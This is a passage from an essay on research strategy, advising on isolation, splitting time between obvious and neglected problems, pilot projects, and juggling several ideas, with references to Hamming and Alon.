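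Students have less secure careers than their supervisors. The biologist Alon (2009) compares problems by how feasible and how interesting they are, and argues that the best choice changes over a scientist's career. New students and postdocs in his lab may not commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading and discussing. A professor with a ten-year question could give each student a part that would be worth publishing even if the larger idea failed.

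### Isolation and splitting one's time

People who work on neglected problems often work alone. tsvibt expects them to have fewer collaborators and mentors, and less funding and political influence. Hamming noticed that scientists who kept their office doors closed got more done at first, but ten years later they were often working on slightly the wrong problems. He could not prove that the closed door was the cause. Still, someone with no close colleagues can lose months to a mistake that another person would have noticed in a day, so a plan for neglected work should include regular meetings with critics.

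Obvious work can provide company as well as income. tsvibt suggests balancing the hardest problems with more legible ones and keeping ways to retreat. tsvibt also says that some people aren't suited to research on the hardest problems, and that deciding against it is better than taking a loosely related job and pretending that the job addresses the hard part.

Splitting time evenly for the whole 24 months, however, is usually a poor plan. In the staged example, spending half the time on obvious work yields 12 units. If the neglected idea needs the full 24 months, the half spent on it yields nothing. Even if half the work gave half the chance of success, the expected total would be 19.5 units, less than obvious work alone.

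It makes more sense to split time during the pilot. At one day a week, three months of full-time work takes 15 months. A failed pilot still uses only three months of work, but a successful one leaves only nine months for the main project. Working half-time, the researcher finishes the pilot in six months and has 18 left. The delay may be worth accepting for someone who needs to keep a job or produce visible results, but it is a serious drawback when the deadline is close.

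*When to Quit* recommends keeping about five projects in mind, re-ranking them regularly and working on the best two or three. Hamming did something similar by reserving Friday afternoons, about 10% of his time, for large questions about where his field was going. But he also thought that someone with a really important problem should keep it at the centre of their attention. A researcher could follow both pieces of advice by pursuing several ideas until one passes its pilot, then spending nearly all their time on it.
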